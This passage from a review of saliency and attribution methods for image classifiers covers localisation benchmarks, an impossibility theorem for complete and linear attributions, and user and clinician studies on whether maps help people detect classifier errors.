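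Smoothing also had a large effect. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients maps of the input, blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide (slightly wider than one 224-pixel cell), located the correct cell better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The score on the grids increased with the width of the filter, which suggests that positive and negative values cancelled in the wrong cells and left a positive sum in the right one. This supports the reasoning behind XRAI, that sums over regions can be informative even when single pixels aren't. The support is limited to very large regions, however, because the test measures only how well a map locates the correct quarter of the picture.

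The same blur did not help gradient times input on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which recentres the signals between layers and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added it to VGG11, smoothing stopped helping there too. In the 2023 version of the study, they found the same trends in deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. They also found that relevance propagation could beat all the other methods, but only with carefully chosen rules and settings.

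### Planted shapes and a random map

Other tests plant a feature that determines the label. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) used 8-by-8-pixel images in which four pixels form a T or an L. The background carries no information about the class, so a network can beat chance only by using the shape. Small networks reached 80% to 94% accuracy.

The study proposes two maps built from the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix of the products of the derivatives for every pair of pixels, averaged over the training set. Its diagonal contains one number per pixel:

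$$m_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \left( \frac{\partial S(x^{(s)})}{\partial x_j} \right)^2$$

Here $S$ is the logit of the class predicted for training picture $x^{(s)}$. AGOP-Global displays $m_j$, which gives the same map for every picture. AGOP-Weighted multiplies the size of each picture's gradient by $\sqrt{m_j / \max m}$, which gives more weight to pixels that are important throughout the training set.

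The table gives the mean intersection over union of each map with the planted shape. In the additive task, the shape's pixels are brighter than the background. In the multiplicative task, the shape scales the background's values. In the third task, the shape appears at a random position and angle. The last column comes from CLEVR-XAI, a set of rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects, where the task for a ResNet-18 was to classify each scene by its more common material.

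| Map | Additive | Multiplicative | Moving shape | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 | 0.129 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 0.128 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
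| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |

No method was best on every task. Integrated Gradients was by far the best for a moving shape but worse than random on the multiplicative task. AGOP-Global did well when the shape stayed in one place and failed when it moved, as expected, since its map is the same for every picture. Grad-CAM had only a 3-by-3 grid on these tiny pictures, so its low scores don't carry over to networks with finer grids.

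Katakam correctly reports that AGOP-Weighted beats Integrated Gradients by 18% on the rendered scenes (last column), but so does the random map. Only SmoothGrad and AGOP-Global scored above the random map. The human-made answer is also less certain here than in the small pictures, because it includes all the objects, while the network may need only a few of them to judge which material is more common.

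In a fourth task, the label depended on an exclusive-or combination of pixel values, and every map failed. Most of the published overlap scores for this task are negative. Intersection over union cannot be negative, so the scores evidently measure something else.

The planted shapes also allow a check on deletion and insertion. In the additive task, Grad-CAM had the best scores on both tests (0.442 for deletion and 0.638 for insertion), yet its highest point never fell on the shape. Integrated Gradients scored slightly worse on both (0.463 and 0.636), though its highest point was on the shape in 70% of the pictures. On the rendered scenes, the two tests did not separate the gradient and Integrated Gradients from the random map, as all three scored 0.479 for deletion and 0.503 for insertion.

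### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Tests on examples cannot rule out that a better method might answer every question about a network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, each of a single feature, then each feature's attribution is the same as it would be for its own function alone.

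The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and wants to decide between two statements about a feature, such as "brightening this pixel slightly raises the score" and "brightening it slightly lowers the score". A rule for deciding has two success rates, one for each statement, and each rate is the worst over all the models for which that statement is true. Under two assumptions, the success rates satisfy

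$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already reaches a sum of 1.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. A black baseline satisfies this assumption for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The second assumption is that the class of possible models includes models with any behaviour of interest near the picture, joined to a function made of two linear pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

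A model with a single pixel shows why this causes trouble. If the pixel's value is 0.5 and the baseline is 0, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(0.5) - f(0)$, because there is only one feature.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Slope near 0.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | −2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.4 |

Model B's output rises to 0.9 at a pixel value of 0.4 and then falls. A and B have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises the output of one and lowers that of the other. A and C behave identically near the photograph but have attributions of opposite sign. The attribution depends on the distant baseline, which is irrelevant to how the output responds to brightening the pixel. The proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart, and the result extends to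 groups of features, so using superpixels doesn't avoid the problem.

The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over simple models. For $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, suppose the picture is $x = 1$ and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The attribution is then $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for 30% of the models. They state an error rate above 25% for a whole family of such cases, but their condition on the baseline is too weak to guarantee this. The problem becomes serious only when the baseline is far from the picture. A single baseline of 0.9 meets the condition, but the signs then differ for less than 1% of the models.

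Experiments with trained networks gave similar results for single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three datasets (MNIST, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10). For a sample of pixels, they tested whether attributions could predict if raising or lowering the pixel's value would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing. So did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, although these three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, so they don't show that maps are equally useless for finding an important region.

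The theorem shows that attributions with two particular properties can't be used to answer certain questions unless one knows more about the model. For a linear model, they can. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to that description. It proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rank them differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two equally accurate networks may well rank them in opposite orders, in which case no single ranking can be faithful to both.

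Bilodeau and colleagues also show what remains possible. For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that doesn't. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs and look. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of change in the feature, and the question is whether it ever reaches a size of $\varepsilon$, starting from zero, within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

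$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently, so ten pixels of a watermark take about 20,000 runs for 90%. Changing every pixel in a superpixel by the same amount makes the superpixel a single feature. The output can then change faster, but even with $L = 10$, 57 runs are enough for 90%. This tests only whether a uniform change to the region matters, which is often what someone who suspects a watermark wants to know.

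## Whether the maps help people find errors in a classifier

A faithful map helps someone find an error in a classifier only if that person can read it and draw the right conclusion. The tests so far score maps without asking anyone to use them, so they don't measure whether people can do this.

### Whether regions are easier to understand than pixels

Developers of region methods often say that people understand regions more easily than scattered pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues make this claim for XRAI and support it with a single study, by Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*. That study used no superpixels. Five ophthalmologists examined retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and then compared two displays of the same Integrated Gradients map. Two of the five assessed each photograph. The study used three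 displays:

- **Plain.** Brightness is proportional to attribution. A few very high values make almost everything else look black. In one example, the 500 highest-ranked pixels, roughly all that a viewer could see, held only 7.7% of the total attribution.
- **Clipped.** Values above the 95th percentile are capped and those below the 30th are set to zero, so that many more pixels become visible.
- **Outlined.** Image processing fills small holes, removes stray specks and draws borders around the connected areas with the most attribution.

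| Comparison | Photographs | Preferred, about 2 to 1 | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or clipped | 87 | Plain | Plain missed important features; clipped marked irrelevant ones |
| Clipped or outlined | 51 | Outlined | Outlined missed more features than clipped |

The second comparison gives the claim some support, since the doctors preferred outlined areas to scattered pixels. But the outlines also left the photograph visible, which may explain part of the preference. Sundararajan and colleagues measured which display the doctors felt supported their assessment, but did not measure the accuracy of their diagnoses.

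Choosing maps by preference can even make errors harder to find. One clipped map marked a notch at the edge of a retinal photograph. The notch is not a sign of disease, but Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that certain cameras took more of the photographs with certain grades of disease, so the network may have learned to use it. A doctor could reasonably call that mark irrelevant, even though it may be the most useful one on the map for someone checking the classifier.

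Other evidence for the claim is weaker. Hartley and colleagues infer from the popularity of Grad-CAM and LIME that regions are easier to understand, but that popularity could also reflect the methods' speed or convenient software. They chose not to test SWAG on people, because human judgements of explanations are vulnerable to confirmation bias. Gong and colleagues cite a 2018 study of knee scans by Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues as evidence that interpretations help experts with diagnosis. The experts in that study received the model's predictions, so it doesn't show that maps help.

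Knab and colleagues asked 87 people, recruited online, to rate LIME superpixel maps of 20 pictures from 1 to 5. The maps differed only in how the image was segmented. The last column gives a version of the deletion score, measured on the full set of 100 pictures.

| Segmentation | Average rating | Times rated best | Incremental deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything (DSEG-LIME) | 4.16 | 1,042 | 1.12 |
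| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 253 | 1.49 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 | 0.81 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 205 | 0.79 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 | 1.57 |

The participants clearly preferred segments that follow whole objects. Watershed had the best deletion score but the second-lowest rating, so the ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness. But DSEG-LIME led on a different check, in which removing the highlighted segments changed the prediction for 72 of the 100 pictures, compared with 44 for Watershed.

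Superpixels may also be a poor unit for explanations. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* traces the difficulty of understanding LIME's explanations partly to its superpixels and proposes a version based on concepts instead. None of these studies showed people pixel maps and superpixel maps of the same model side by side, so we can't tell from them whether the grouping itself makes a map easier to understand.

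### Finding a cue that the classifier should not use

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's explanations on 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They used their deliberately flawed classifier, which labels any animal in snow a wolf. The students saw ten predictions, eight of them right. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the explanations.

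| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who hadn't named snow did so after seeing the maps. The size of the change suggests a real benefit, although no comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without the maps. The task was also unusually easy, because snow fills a large part of the picture and anyone can recognise it.

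*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,150 participants across three tasks, one of which returned to huskies and wolves. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's predictions and maps, then predicted its output for new pictures. This tests understanding more directly than asking whether a map looks helpful. Maps helped people recognise the background bias in the husky task and learn how a classifier told leaves apart, but did not help them understand a classifier's failures on ImageNet.

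*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to make a more realistic decision, whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for customers. They saw the classifier's predictions with gradient-based maps. Some versions were defective, for example because they had learned from wrong labels or relied on the background. The participants based their judgements mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right, and largely failed to identify defective models from the maps. Yet in the part of the study without participants, attribution methods could reveal that a network relied on the background, so a map can contain evidence of a defect without changing people's decisions.

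*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, tested whether three kinds of explanation reveal cues that the user doesn't know to look for: attribution maps, explanations based on human-defined concepts, and rankings of training examples by influence. The networks were trained on images with artificial cues that gave away the label. All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on an artificial cue when it didn't.

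These results suggest that a map is most useful for checking a suspicion about a visible object in a particular place, and often fails when the cue is diffuse or unsuspected. The studies fit this pattern to different degrees:

| Study | Cue | Fit with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Snow, visible in a large area | Partial: maps helped, but most students had not named snow beforehand |
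| Colin and colleagues | Background, parts of leaves, ImageNet failures | Good: maps helped with the first two only |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Background and other defects | Partial: maps could reveal the background, but people still relied on the predictions |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Artificial cues unknown to the user | Good, especially for blur |

The husky results show that a map can reveal an unsuspected cue if the cue is large, familiar and present in many pictures. But maps can also give false alarms. If a map marks a hospital's tag on an X-ray, the network may be using the tag, or the method may mark tags whether or not the network uses them. Removing the tag and running the classifier again distinguishes the two cases, so maps are more useful for suggesting which cues to test than for confirming that the network uses them.

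Benchmarks with planted triggers check whether a map marks the known trigger. This avoids relying on human judgement, but it provides little evidence of what a person would notice. Segment Attribution Tables could make a rare cue easier to notice if someone has thought to list it.

### Noticing that a single prediction is wrong

People who work with a classifier often have the narrower task of deciding whether to accept its answer for one picture. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen studied this in 2021 with 320 lay people and 11 experts, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. Participants saw a picture and the classifier's label and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw the most similar training pictures.

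On ImageNet, maps were no more effective than similar training pictures. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. The scores that researchers use to compare maps automatically also correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together, so a better deletion or localisation score doesn't imply that a map is more useful for this task.

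HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, had nearly 1,000 participants and tested Grad-CAM and three methods that build explanations into the network. The explanations made people more inclined to believe the classifier, even when it was wrong. They also did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which predictions were right.

An invented example shows how this can cancel the benefit. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. Someone who accepts every answer makes 80 correct judgements. With maps, the same person accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives 72 correct acceptances and 8 correct rejections, again a total of 80. The person now checks every picture but makes no more correct judgements than before. If the maps made wrong answers slightly more convincing, the total would fall below 80.

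The pattern about visible cues does not predict these results either way, because the errors in these studies had no single cause that a person could look for. A faithful map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not whether it used them correctly. If a classifier mistakes one breed of terrier for another, the map may mark the dog's face, just as it would for a correct prediction.

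### Medical images

Maps of medical scans are often meant to show a doctor where the disease is, but most methods did this poorly in the chest X-ray tests by Arun and colleagues. In 2022, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, compared maps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. It also measured how well a separate group of radiologists matched the same outlines.

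Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its maps were also more accurate when the network was more confident, which makes them less useful for finding errors, because doctors need the most help when the network is unsure. As in all localisation tests, the networks may also have used evidence outside the outlines.

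Reader studies measure how the maps affect doctors' decisions. In 2018, for *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal photographs with no help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and an Integrated Gradients map. The predicted grades improved accuracy overall. Compared with no help, the grades and maps together improved accuracy for patients who had diabetic retinopathy but reduced it for patients who didn't. The maps highlight some areas even in a healthy eye, which may encourage doctors to see disease there.

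In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested directly whether maps protect clinicians from a biased classifier. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from models that were deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older, or chronic lung disease whenever the X-ray was blurred. The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%.

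| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, prediction and map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and map | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), so the study can't rule out either no benefit or a moderate one. The result fits the pattern from the earlier studies, because a patient's age and the blur of an X-ray have no single location and a busy clinician has no reason to suspect either.

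*Care to Explain?*, a 2024 study by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, found a similar imbalance between correct and incorrect advice. The 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, accompanied by either highlighted regions or similar images from earlier cases.

| Physicians' accuracy | Highlighted regions | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
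| Advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighted regions helped physicians accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice, so their value depends heavily on how often the system is right. Nguyen and colleagues found maps no better than similar pictures on ImageNet, but this study found a clear advantage for regions when the advice was correct. However, the regions came from a simulated system, so the result shows how physicians respond to highlighting rather than how well any attribution method works.

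*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions. Their balanced accuracy, which weights melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 2.8 percentage points higher with a system that explained its diagnoses than with one that gave only a diagnosis. The explanations named the diagnostic features that dermatologists use, as well as showing a map, so the gain can't be credited to highlighting. A named feature at a marked spot may be easier to question than a patch of colour.

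### Sorting maps by the user's question

Some failures may occur because a map shows the answer to a different question from the one its reader has in mind. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose sorting maps along two axes: whether the question concerns one outcome or a contrast with another, and whether it concerns a single class or a group of classes.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
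|---|---|---|
| **One outcome** | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| **Contrast** | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a car and not a truck? |

Mixed questions are also possible, such as why the picture shows a sports car and not any other car. Fur texture may explain why the network chose husky over shih-tzu but not why it chose dog over cat, so a reader who doesn't know which question the map answers can misread it.

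Elisha and colleagues designed four new scores for such questions. To compute each one, they black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10% and track the class probabilities. They tested ten combinations of method and network type on four networks and three datasets. The table gives two of the new scores and the ordinary deletion score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) integrates gradients across several layers of the network as well as the input.

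| Method | Contrast between two classes (higher is better) | One group (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 46.17 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 42.58 | 14.73 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 41.66 | 14.59 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 33.16 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 27.64 | 18.45 |

IIA, which three of the paper's four authors helped develop, came first on all four new scores. These scores rank the methods in almost the same order as deletion does, so they add little when choosing between methods, though they may still help in judging how well a single map answers a single question.

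Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the scores can't be compared this way, because their formulas give them different ranges. A group's score is the average fall in probability across its classes. A group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall can't exceed 0.2. Scores around 46 must therefore use a scale that the formula doesn't show.

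The score for a contrast between two classes has a more basic weakness. It uses a map of the evidence for class $B$ over class $A$ and measures

$$\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha \big[ f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha) \big]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the picture without its top-ranked share $\alpha$ of pixels, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two probabilities. In the experiments, $A$ is the network's top class and $B$ a runner-up from the same group. Suppose the network gives husky 0.90 and another breed 0.05. The difference is 0.85 before any pixel disappears, and it stays there for as long as the map removes only pixels that the network ignores. A map that found no evidence for the other breed could therefore score well.

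The reported evaluation of these scores is automatic, so it doesn't show whether people understand a map better when they know which question it answers. Both axes also describe questions about classes, but someone looking for an error often has a question about a cue, such as whether the classifier would still predict "wolf" without the snow.
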